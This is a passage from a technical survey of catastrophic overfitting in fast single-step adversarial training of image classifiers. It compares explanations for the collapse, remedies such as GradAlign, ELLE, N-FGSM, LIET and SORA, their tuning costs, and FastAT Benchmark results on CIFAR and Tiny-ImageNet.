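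|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1.6 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the loss rises in a straight line along the FGSM step and is highest at the end of the full step. Afterwards, the loss at first climbs by 1.5 per level. At that rate it would reach 12.1 at eight levels, but the true loss there is 0.05. FGSM steps past the peak and lands on an image that the network classifies correctly and with confidence. Training on that image changes the weights very little, so the region of high loss closer to the original image remains, and a PGD step of two levels lands inside it.

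Measurements on real networks show the same shape. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, accuracy fell steadily as the FGSM perturbation grew before the collapse, but after the collapse it was lowest at about 20% of the full step and rose again beyond that. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* found the highest loss near the middle of the budget in an FGSM-RS network that had collapsed because of a 14/255 step. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows a plain FGSM network that withstands the full perturbation but fails at smaller ones.

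The loss surface becomes steep as well as curved. In Kim and colleagues' run, the squared length of the image gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine between the two fell from 0.95 to 0.05, meaning their directions had become almost unrelated.

They also reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained at 10/255. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies small differences between neighbouring pixels, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter to zero made the loss nearly as linear as it had been before the collapse. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

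The peak close to the image may form only after the network has lost its robustness. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* follows one collapse batch by batch, from the end of epoch 12. The network was robust for the first 140 batches. Between batches 140 and 392, accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero, and FGSM perturbations of every length stopped fooling the network. The peak appeared only after that, when short perturbations became more damaging than long ones.

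### Pan's weight-drift account

Pan looked at the weights instead of the loss surface. He retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM at 8/255 under Pan and Yao's benchmark protocol. Every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch, he saved both the current weights and their exponential moving average, in which each new batch counts for 0.05%. Across three seeds, robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21.

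| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy, current weights | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy, current weights | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. Pan saved checkpoints every 25 batches and found that the steep part of the fall took only 75 batches.

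Before testing the averaged network, Pan recomputed its batch-normalisation statistics from 4,096 training images. With the old statistics, the network did no better than guessing, so anyone who skips this step will miss the effect.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α going from 0 to 1

He did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the one-step attack at every point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along each path. On the six paths from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77%, mostly beyond α = 0.6, and the training loss was no lower at the end than at the start.

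From this, Pan argues that the collapse comes from random noise in the weight updates, not from the network finding a better solution to its training problem. The noise moves the weights in directions that barely affect the training loss, so the loss gradient does not push them back, and they keep drifting until the network has lost its robustness.

The flat loss is weaker evidence than it seems. It depends on the one-step attack, so once that attack fails, the loss can stay low however vulnerable the network has become. The protocol also uses heavily smoothed labels, which give the correct class only about 64% of the weight. With these labels, the lowest possible loss is about 1.44, and assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives 2.30. If Pan's measurements used the same labels, a 7.5% change covers a sizeable part of the range between those two values.

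The average may also have avoided collapse partly because it changes slowly. The latest 100 batches make up only about 5% of it, so a sudden change takes time to show. Pan checked collapsed runs from the benchmark over a longer period. On CIFAR-10, the average did not collapse within 100 epochs in seven of 11 runs, which a short delay cannot explain. It collapsed 6 to 24 epochs late in the other four. On CIFAR-100, however, it eventually collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

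Over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack dropped from 0.79 to 0.32. Measurements taken once per epoch usually miss this brief warning; the epoch-level statistics Pan tried gave a warning in only three of the 11 runs. Images also lose their robustness at different times. About 16% of the initially robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image, starting with those the network had classified by the smallest margins. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second training run.

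### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the average is still robust when the current weights fail, training can return to it. Pan's rule works as follows:

1. After each epoch, measure PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images.
2. If it is more than eight points below the best value so far, replace the current weights with their average.
3. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and allow no more than five in the whole run.

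The threshold must fall within a narrow range. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in every observed collapse it dropped at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch. In one run, the network recovered with a threshold of eight points. With a threshold of ten, the run failed because the reset came an epoch later, after the averaged weights had deteriorated. Resetting the same run at a fixed epoch, without any detection, also worked, so the recovery came from the averaged weights.

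Pan applied the rule to his own one-step method, which adds loss terms that keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule, and none of four collapsed with it. But only one of the four runs with the rule ever triggered a reset. One of the other three used a seed that had collapsed without the rule, so it must have avoided collapse by chance.

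The rule only helps when a collapse shows up on the held-out images, so it could not have detected that seed's original collapse. Accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images stayed at 59%, while accuracy under PGD-50 on the test set fell to 25.6% and clean accuracy rose to 92.6%.

Four successful runs are also too few to establish reliability. Pan notes that they are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

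The rule did not keep plain FGSM robust. Without the cap on resets, it reset the model 68 times in 100 epochs, returning it to an average that was itself getting worse. Pan attributes this to drift in a consistent direction, which averaging does not cancel. This leaves a gap in the theory. His argument for why the average stays robust assumes that drift has no consistent direction, but his most detailed measurements of a collapse come from plain FGSM, where he says it does.

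### Distorted decision boundaries

Kim and colleagues attribute the sudden loss of robustness to the fixed length of the training perturbation. Their explanation resembles Wong and colleagues' idea that a network trained only on perturbations of the maximum allowed size stays vulnerable to smaller ones. Kim and colleagues measured this weakness as distortion, which is the share of images misclassified at some shorter distance among those the network classifies correctly both unmodified and after the full step. They checked 100 points along the full step for each image.

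In a 200-epoch FGSM-RS run, distortion appeared when robustness first collapsed, disappeared when robustness recovered, and returned with the final collapse. Training with PGD-2 or seven-step TRADES produced no distortion.

If the fixed length causes the collapse, varying the length should prevent it. Kim and colleagues tested this by dividing each one-step perturbation into equal parts and training on the first point that the network misclassified. Training stayed stable, and the network reached nearly 100% accuracy under PGD-7 on the training images.

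Other experiments suggest that perturbation length doesn't fully explain the loss of robustness. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, PGD-10 training on only full-length perturbations worked as well as usual, so such perturbations are safe if the attack chooses good directions. In the batch-by-batch record, robustness vanished before short perturbations became more damaging than full-length ones.

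*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* also describes a collapse without this distortion. Training used a single step of DeepFool as the attack, which estimates how far each image must move to change its label. The collapse was slow, lasting from about epoch 36 to epoch 65, and longer perturbations remained more damaging than shorter ones. The attack failed because its perturbations had become too small. Distortion therefore seems to be the form a collapse takes under a fixed-length attack, and may be more a result of the collapse than its cause.

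### Forgotten shared features

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) connects the collapse to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps the network rule out birds and frogs, but it also raises the score for "truck" when the correct label is "car". Once the training loss is low, the network can lower it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that belong to one class, which hurts robustness on new images.

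To measure the effect, they calculated how much each feature in the last layer contributes to a class's score on attacked images, then compared these contributions between every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. In ordinary multi-step training at 8/255, the total fell from 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint to 9.0 at the end, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. After a collapse in single-step training, the total was 2.1.

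The account predicts that a network drops shared features sooner when the budget is larger, and Wei and colleagues proved this for a simple linear model with three classes. But a one-step attack works well on a linear model, so the proof doesn't explain why robustness to PGD disappears while robustness to FGSM rises. It also doesn't explain why a network loses shared features over many epochs in multi-step training but in about one epoch during a collapse.

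Wei and colleagues also argue that smoothed labels preserve shared features and so reduce robust overfitting. If forgetting these features caused the collapse too, smoothing should help prevent it, but Pan's plain FGSM runs used strong label smoothing and still collapsed by epoch 21. Wei and colleagues did not test whether preserving shared features prevents a collapse, so the low similarity score may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

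### A backdoor-like shortcut

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to respond to the pattern instead of the picture. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM creates such triggers by accident. As in label leaking, the perturbations may contain a faint pattern typical of each class. The network learns a separate pathway that responds to this pattern, while its ordinary pathway still classifies clean images. This would explain why accuracy under FGSM rises and why the network fails against PGD, which produces different perturbations.

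They tested the idea by keeping a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalising the network when new perturbations resembled that average. At 16/255, the final FGSM-RS network had 33.99% accuracy under PGD-10 with the penalty and 0.00% without it. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch also restored stable training, but the collapse tended to return, as expected if the attack kept producing the pattern.

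Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks contain some weights far from the average size in their layer. A penalty on these outliers kept all three runs stable at 16/255, whereas ordinary weight decay did not. The same penalty helped against images deliberately altered with a faint pattern for each class. With patterns of up to 4/255, clean accuracy was 17.50% after ordinary training and 86.71% with the penalty. With patterns of up to 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 46.57%.

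This account fits less well with the finding that, after a collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, because a trigger should differ between classes. Zhao and colleagues argue that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation. This is possible, but comparing whole perturbations gives no direct evidence for it.

### Where the accounts fit together

These explanations are largely compatible. Distortion describes the loss surface after a collapse, weight drift describes how the network got there, and a learned trigger could explain why the loss is so low at the FGSM example. The network may also lose shared features along the way.

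The accounts conflict over whether the collapse lowers the training loss. In the feature and backdoor accounts it does, and that is why the network changes. Pan finds no such gain at the end of his paths. Both could be true at different times. Noise may first carry the weights to a point where FGSM stops working, after which the network can lower its loss by using information in the perturbation. The weak region's delayed appearance in the batch-by-batch record is consistent with this order but does not prove it.

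Researchers also disagree about where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect a limited set of outlying weights. Pan concludes that the damage is spread across many layers, because restoring the 20% of parts that had changed most in a collapsed network raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. The two experiments used different attacks and budgets, so the damage may differ between them.

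Varying the step length, penalising class patterns, suppressing outlying weights and returning to averaged weights have all prevented collapses. Each remedy is based on a different explanation, so its success does little to show which explanation is correct. A better test would measure distortion, shared features, class patterns and outlying weights every few dozen batches through the same collapse, to see which changes first. No published experiment appears to have done this.

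## Methods that prevent the collapse and what they cost

The response to a collapse that takes the least computation is to stop training and go back to weights from before it. Most other methods try to keep the one-step attack accurate throughout training by penalising curvature in the loss, adding noise or changing the attack's step. Many of these methods add little computation to each batch but work only with settings specific to one dataset.

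### Early stopping

Wong and colleagues check for the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch per epoch. If accuracy under PGD has dropped sharply, they stop training and return to the last saved weights. An epoch of one-step training on CIFAR-10 takes about 780 passes, so the check adds less than 1% to the computation. At ε = 8/255, two versions that otherwise ended at 0.00% robust accuracy reached 38.86% with the zero start and 40.38% with the oversized step of 16/255.

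Both figures are well below the 46.06% that FGSM-RS reached in a full run. One likely reason is that stopping early skips the end of the cyclic schedule, when the weights settle. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that early stopping also often lowers clean accuracy considerably. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, FGSM-RS with early stopping reached 22.24% under PGD-50 with ten restarts, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training. Pan's rule of resetting to averaged weights lets the run continue, but it also relies on a PGD check to detect the collapse.

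### GradAlign

FGSM finds the exact worst case if the image gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned this condition into a penalty called GradAlign:

Ω = 1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

Here η is random noise between −ε and ε. Training minimises the loss on the FGSM example plus λΩ, where the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ω is 0 when the two gradients are parallel and 1 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

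Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and the loss gradient is (3, 1) at the image and (1, 3) at the noisy point. The cosine is 6/10, so Ω is 0.4, and with λ = 0.2 the penalty adds 0.08 to the loss. But both gradients have the same signs, so FGSM would produce the same perturbation from either point. GradAlign therefore also penalises curvature that does not change the attack.

*SORA*, by Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), makes a related objection. GradAlign straightens the loss in random directions, most of which no attack would use, and the paper argues that this lowers clean accuracy. Its CIFAR-10 results offer little support, since GradAlign has 82.40% clean accuracy, compared with 79.90% for the paper's method.

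An untrained network already has well-aligned gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the cosine is at least 0.5 in a very wide single-layer network with random weights, and they measured 0.85 in a ResNet-18 before training. This initial alignment explains why FGSM training works at first, and the penalty only has to preserve it.

GradAlign takes a lot of computation because its regularizer, Ω, is made of gradients. Reducing Ω means differentiating those gradients again with respect to the weights, which requires a second-order backward pass. On a V100, training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Based on the number of passes alone, PGD-5 training would take the same time. *SORA* estimates that GradAlign also needs about three times the memory per batch.

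With the penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 stayed stable for 200 epochs, and at budgets as large as 32/255 in shorter runs. Clean accuracy matched that of PGD-10 training. The penalty also stabilised PGD-2 training at a budget of 16/255. It is less reliable on wide networks. In *SORA*'s tests of a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 7.74% with a standard deviation of 10.83 points, so some runs must have collapsed.

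### ELLE

Efficient local linearity enforcement (ELLE), published in 2024, also penalises curvature but needs only loss values. For each image, the program draws two random points xₐ and x_b within the budget and a random fraction r between 0 and 1. It then computes the loss at the point x_c that lies a fraction r of the way from xₐ to x_b. If the loss is straight, its value at x_c is the weighted average of the values at the two ends. The penalty is the squared difference:

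(L(x_c) − (1 − r) · L(xₐ) − r · L(x_b))²

If the losses at the two ends are 0.5 and 0.9 and x_c lies a quarter of the way from the first to the second, a linear loss would be 0.6 at x_c. If the actual loss is 0.7, the error is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.01. This term usually has a weight of 1,000 or more, so it adds at least 10 to the loss.

ELLE needs no second-order backward pass, but it evaluates the loss at three extra points per image. In Teymourian and colleagues' comparison, it took twice as long as their own method and used three times the memory. The squaring can also make training numerically unstable. On WideResNets, the penalty sometimes grew to around 10²⁰ and overflowed, and the CIFAR-100 networks ended with clean accuracy of 2.17%.

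### N-FGSM and ZeroGrad

N-FGSM prevents the collapse with strong noise and unclipped perturbations instead of a penalty. Like FGSM-RS, it needs two passes per batch and no extra memory. It works well on CIFAR-10 but not on every dataset, because the noise and step sizes stay fixed even when the loss becomes more curved.

Golgooni and colleagues proposed ZeroGrad in 2021. Its attack starts from random noise, sets the smallest gradient entries to zero and moves only the remaining pixels, by 2ε. A setting q between 0 and 1 controls the cut-off.

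Small gradients are unreliable because a little curvature can cancel them. If a single pixel value moves by eight levels and the loss curves downward at 0.002 per level squared, the curvature reduces the change in loss by ½ × 0.002 × 8² = 0.064. With a gradient of 0.1 per level, the step still raises the loss by 0.8 − 0.064 = 0.736. With a gradient of 0.005, the loss changes by 0.04 − 0.064 = −0.024, so the attack makes the image easier to classify. *SORA* explains ZeroGrad with a similar calculation over all pixels. That calculation is only a rough guide because it treats each pixel's curvature as independent of the others, which is not true of real networks.

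ZeroGrad adds almost nothing to the training time, but a cut-off that works for one network can fail on another. With the setting recommended for CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet-18 reached 43.05% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a WideResNet-28 fell to 0.00%. A variant called MultiGrad attacks three copies of each image from different random starts and moves only the pixels whose gradients agree in sign. It reached 43.85% on the WideResNet, but it triples the size of the attack batch and still collapsed at a budget of 16/255.

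### LIET and consistency terms

If a collapsed network infers the correct label from the perturbation, as in label leaking, its output changes when the attack adds the perturbation. A consistency term penalises the difference between the outputs before and after the attack step, which should make the network less likely to learn this shortcut.

Pan, Tang and colleagues introduced LIET in 2025 and described its aim as label information elimination. It compares the two outputs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the class probabilities at the starting point of the attack, Q the probabilities at the adversarial example and M their average. Then

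JS(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ Pₖ ln(Pₖ/Mₖ) + ½ Σₖ Qₖ ln(Qₖ/Mₖ)

With two classes, if the attack lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, the divergence is 0.063. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. FGSM-PGI instead uses the squared difference between the raw scores, which has no upper limit, so a few images with extreme scores could dominate the total.

To train on a consistency term, the program must store the layer outputs of both forward passes and compute weight gradients for both. By the earlier count of matrix products, ordinary one-step training takes five units of work per batch, and the extra gradients add two, an increase of 40%. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, by Mehouachi and Jabari, reports increases of 40% and 42% on CIFAR-10 for two methods with the squared-difference term. LIET's published training time is 31% longer than plain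 FGSM's.

A consistency term does not rule out a collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari trained three networks with a random start, the FGSM step and the squared-difference term. In one of them, PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. LIET uses a different term, so this failure is not direct evidence against it, but three runs per dataset are too few to show that LIET is safe from collapse.

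### Steps chosen from the shape of the gradient

Mehouachi and Jabari begin with a difference between two kinds of budget. In their CIFAR-10 runs, one-step training collapsed when the budget limited the change to each pixel value, but not when it limited the perturbation's ordinary length. Their method, lp-FGSM, uses budgets in between. For a number p of at least 2, it limits

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

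to ε. With p = 2 this is the ordinary length, and as p grows it approaches the largest change to any single value. If g is the image gradient, the best single step is

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

When p is infinite, q = 1, so the last factor becomes 1 and the step is plain FGSM. With a smaller p, pixels with small gradients move less, which is similar to ZeroGrad but less extreme.

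No fixed p worked everywhere. On CIFAR-10, training collapsed somewhere between p = 16 and p = 32, and on CIFAR-100 it already failed at 16. Values of 2 and 4 were stable but gave only 20% to 40% accuracy under PGD-50. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore choose p separately for each image, from how concentrated its gradient is. They measure this with the participation ratio, which they adapted from quantum mechanics:

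PR = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

For an image with d pixel values, PR equals d if all the gradient's entries have the same size and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step is √(PR/d), so the angle grows as PR falls. In their experiments, PR dropped sharply at the start of a collapse.

The rule lowers p until the angle is small enough. Let τ be the cosine of the target angle and ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁ the share of each entry. The entropy gap ΔH is the plain average of −ln ρᵢ minus the average weighted by ρᵢ. A first-order approximation then gives

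q = 1 + (τ · √(d/PR) − 1) / ΔH

Mehouachi and Jabari recommend cutting the current angle by a fraction β, between 1% and 10%, instead of fixing τ. The two versions can behave quite differently, as these calculations for gradients with only four entries show:

| Gradient | PR | Angle | p with τ = 0.9 | p with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 3.0 | 30° | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| (10, 1, 1, 1) | 1.6 | 50° | 4.0 | 12.8 |

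With a budget of 8 levels and β = 0.1, the method moves the first image's four pixels by 7.5, 6.7, 6.7 and 6.7 levels, while FGSM moves each by 8.

Mehouachi and Jabari describe their method as lowering p when gradients become concentrated. In this small example, it does so with a fixed target, but with the recommended β it raises p slightly, because the target angle widens along with the current one. Real gradients may behave better. In the collapses Mehouachi and Jabari measured, the entropy gap shrank together with PR, which pushes p down.

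Shorter steps may account for part of lp-FGSM's benefit. If all 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, p = 64 moves every pixel value by 7.1 levels instead of 8. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already made plain FGSM about as robust as FGSM-RS by using steps of seven levels. Comparing lp-FGSM with plain FGSM steps of the same average length would separate the effect of the gradient's shape from the effect of the step's length.

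The method needs no extra passes and adds about 2% to the training time. Its advantage over N-FGSM depends heavily on the test. On a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it led by 12 points under PGD-50 (37.16% to 25.11%) but by only 3.4 under AutoAttack. At 8/255, the lead under AutoAttack was 0.8 points. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained from ordinary pretrained weights scored 28.35% under PGD-50 at 4/255, two points above de Jorge and colleagues' result for N-FGSM.

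The right β varies between datasets. Mehouachi and Jabari used 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for CIFAR-100 in their main experiments. Under Pan and Yao's protocol, they chose 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and reused it on CIFAR-100, where training collapsed late in the run. Adding a noisy start and a consistency term stabilized every run on both datasets, but training took 42% to 45% longer than with plain FGSM.

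### Epsilon overfitting

A collapsed network withstands FGSM attacks of some sizes but fails against others, as in the distortion Kim and colleagues describe. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting because the network has adapted to the size of the perturbations used in training.

The accuracies below are for two CIFAR-10 networks that they trained at 8/255:

| Training | Attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 |
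|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 38.17% | 91.33% | 58.07% | 49.33% |
| FGSM | PGD | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| PGD-10 | FGSM | 70.87% | 64.14% | 50.86% | 40.66% |

The FGSM-trained network resisted attacks of size 5/255 much better than attacks of size 3/255. Networks trained with larger budgets performed best at larger attack sizes. Teymourian and colleagues conclude that training perturbations should vary in size and the attack should stop before it steps over the region of high loss.

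### An alarm from gradients already computed

PertAlign is the cosine between the image gradients at the start and end of the attack step, and it is used to check whether the attack is about to overshoot. The attack has already computed the first gradient. Extending the weight update's backward pass to the image gives the second, as in free adversarial training.

If the loss is straight along the step, the gradient does not turn and PertAlign stays near 1. For a small step of size α in direction v,

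1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖h⊥‖², with h = Hv/‖g‖

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values, so Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along the step. Only h⊥, the part of h perpendicular to the gradient, changes the gradient's direction.

In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at about batch 3,775, roughly 50 batches (an eighth of an epoch) before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. Teymourian and colleagues say that PertAlign gives earlier warning than other measures, but in this run the cosine used in GradAlign and the error used in ELLE began to change at about the same time. PertAlign has a clearer advantage in needing no extra pass. Teymourian and colleagues suggest using it to switch to a PGD attack only when a collapse appears imminent, which would make repeated PGD checks unnecessary.

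### How SORA sets its step

SORA uses the same pair of gradients to choose the size of the attack step. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, g′ the gradient at the end and s = sign(g) the direction of the step. The slope of the loss along s is s·g = ‖g‖₁ at the start and s·g′ at the end. Their ratio

ρ = s·g′ / ‖g‖₁

is the share of the slope that remains. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero at a distance of α/(1 − ρ), which is the top of the hill. If a step of eight levels leaves 60% of the slope, the top is 8/0.4 = 20 levels away. If the slope has reversed completely (ρ = −1), the top was at four levels and the step went too far.

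The working version changes this formula in several ways. It averages ρ over past batches, giving the newest batch a weight of 5%, and calls the average v. It also replaces the α in the numerator with a constant and limits the result:

α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v)), or 2ε if v is 1 or more

With v = 0.6, α* is 0.02/0.4 = 0.05, or 12.75 levels. The limit at ε = 8/255 is 16 levels, and the step is shorter than this limit only when v is below about 0.68.

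Each batch then goes as follows:

1. Add random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Make a pass to get the image gradient g.
3. Draw a separate step size for every pixel value, between 0 and α*, and move each value by that amount in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Keep the pixel values between 0 and 1, but do not clip the perturbation to the budget.
5. Make a pass at the new point to get the weight gradients and g′, and update the weights.
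6. Use g and g′ to update v and α* for later batches.

SORA therefore needs two passes per batch and about as much memory as FGSM, but it bases each step size on earlier batches and slightly older weights. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by arguing that weights change little between batches and that a collapse affects nearly all images at once.

On CIFAR-10, v almost never fell far enough to shorten the step, so SORA almost always took its full step, which makes it very similar to N-FGSM. In both methods, the offset of a pixel with a positive gradient lies between −8 and +24 levels and averages +8, although SORA's offsets vary less. This similarity probably explains why their AutoAttack accuracies are almost equal, at 43.83% for SORA and 43.95% for N-FGSM.

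The adaptive step matters more on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. With the full method, PGD-10 accuracy was 45.56%. It fell to 17.23% without the adaptive step size and to 34.08% when the step was clamped. Without the separate random step for each pixel value, it was 45.35%. Nearly all of the benefit in this experiment came from choosing the right step size, although Teymourian and colleagues stress the importance of varied perturbations.

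### SORA's transfer test

Teymourian and colleagues argue that a fast method should work on a new dataset without retuning. They fixed each method's own settings in advance, following earlier papers for the older methods, and trained a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255 on PathMNIST and on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes:

| Method | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST AutoAttack | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 AutoAttack |
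|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

A network that predicts the most common class for every PathMNIST image would score 18.64%, and no attack could lower that score. N-FGSM's score of 1.90% is far worse.

PathMNIST is not a fair test of how well SORA transfers, however, because Teymourian and colleagues used it to choose the constant 0.02 and the 5% weight. They tuned these settings there because the settings had no effect on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the step stayed at its limit. ImageNet-100 is a cleaner test because they did no tuning on it. On that dataset, SORA beats N-FGSM by three points under AutoAttack and almost eight on clean images.

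Other methods also avoided the collapse on PathMNIST. Under AutoAttack, ELLE reached 34.60%, which differs from SORA's result by no more than the variation between runs. PGD-2 reached 40.84% and PGD-10 reached 50.70%. PGD-2 takes three passes per batch and SORA takes two, so PGD-2 scored five points higher with 50% more computation, measured by passes alone.

SORA was less robust than N-FGSM in some comparisons. On Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet, SORA reached 14.31% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM reached 16.58%, although SORA's clean accuracy was six points higher. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, N-FGSM's accuracy under PGD-10 was two points higher than SORA's, but its clean accuracy was again lower.

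### The cost of finding the right settings

Published training times cover a single run with good settings. To see what happens when someone has to look for those settings, Teymourian and colleagues retuned several older methods on PathMNIST. The accuracies below are under PGD-10:

| Method | Recommended settings | Best settings found | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 0.78% | 8.65% | 5 |
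| ZeroGrad | 5.69% | 16.42% | 5 |
| N-FGSM | 18.84% | 37.08% | 7 |
| ELLE | 40.52% | 44.21% | 6 |
| SORA | 45.56% | 46.85% | 27 |

N-FGSM did best on PathMNIST with half the usual step size, but that setting lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%, so it doesn't work well for both datasets. ELLE has a milder version of the same problem. Its best weight on PathMNIST was 16,000, but raising the weight from 1,000 to 16,000 on CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy from 45.10% to 40.70%.

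Tuning N-FGSM can take more computation than the method saves over PGD. N-FGSM needs two passes per batch, so a search of seven runs needs 14 passes per batch in total, compared with 11 for one run of PGD-10. With its usual settings, that single PGD-10 run scored 54.47% on PathMNIST, 17 points higher than the tuned N-FGSM. Even two N-FGSM runs take more passes than one run of PGD-2, which scored 47.50%.

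The search for safe settings takes longer if a method collapses with some random seeds and not others. One successful run then does not prove that a setting is safe, and running each setting three times triples the compute. Shorter trial runs can miss a collapse, because a setting can look safe for most of training and fail near the end, as lp-FGSM did on CIFAR-100.

SORA also requires tuning. Its developers tried 27 combinations of settings on PathMNIST. Raising the constant in the step-size formula from 0.02 to 0.05, with everything else unchanged, lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 19.90%. Other users can skip this search only if the published values work on their data. The learning-rate schedule also differed between the medical datasets and CIFAR-10.

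A laboratory that trains many networks on the same dataset can tune a fast method once and reuse the settings, which may make the tuning worthwhile. Multi-step methods can also need tuning. With the settings recommended for CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on PathMNIST scored 18.64% on both clean and attacked images, the same score as always predicting the most common class.

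## How much robustness the shortcuts give up

The comparison behind the six-minute record of 2020 timed each method only until it reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In longer runs with the same fast techniques, Wong and colleagues got 46.06% from FGSM-RS in 12.17 minutes and 50.69% from PGD-7 in 68.8 minutes. PGD-7 was 4.6 points more robust but took 5.7 times as long. FGSM-RS was the better choice for someone with a quarter of an hour, because PGD-7 took 17.49 minutes just to reach 45%, but PGD-7 was clearly better for someone with more than an hour.

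Newer one-step methods have closed most of this gap on CIFAR-10. The remaining gap depends on the dataset, the perturbation budget and any improvements added to the PGD baseline.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to compare fast methods under equal conditions. They reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs on the same network, using three random seeds and no images beyond the original training set. After every epoch, they measured accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images (1,000 for each CIFAR set and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet). They ran the final tests on the checkpoint with the highest accuracy.

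These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with standard deviations over the three seeds:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 |
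| Plain PGD | 85.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |

LIET has half a point less robust accuracy than averaged PGD and takes 37% of the time. N-FGSM has 2.7 points less and takes 28% of the time. GradAlign takes twice as long as LIET and is less robust.

On the two harder datasets, the order is much the same:

| Training | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Time (s) | Tiny-ImageNet AutoAttack | Time (s) |
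|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 26.90% | 7,015 | 19.77% | 28,573 |
| LIET | 26.64% | 2,344 | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| GradAlign | 25.37% | 5,613 | 17.87% | 35,944 |
| N-FGSM | 24.86% | 2,063 | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| Free | 21.76% | 1,981 | 13.51% | 8,293 |
| Plain PGD | 21.44% | 6,724 | 17.04% | 28,575 |
| FGSM-RS | 21.42% | 2,066 | 16.33% | 8,129 |

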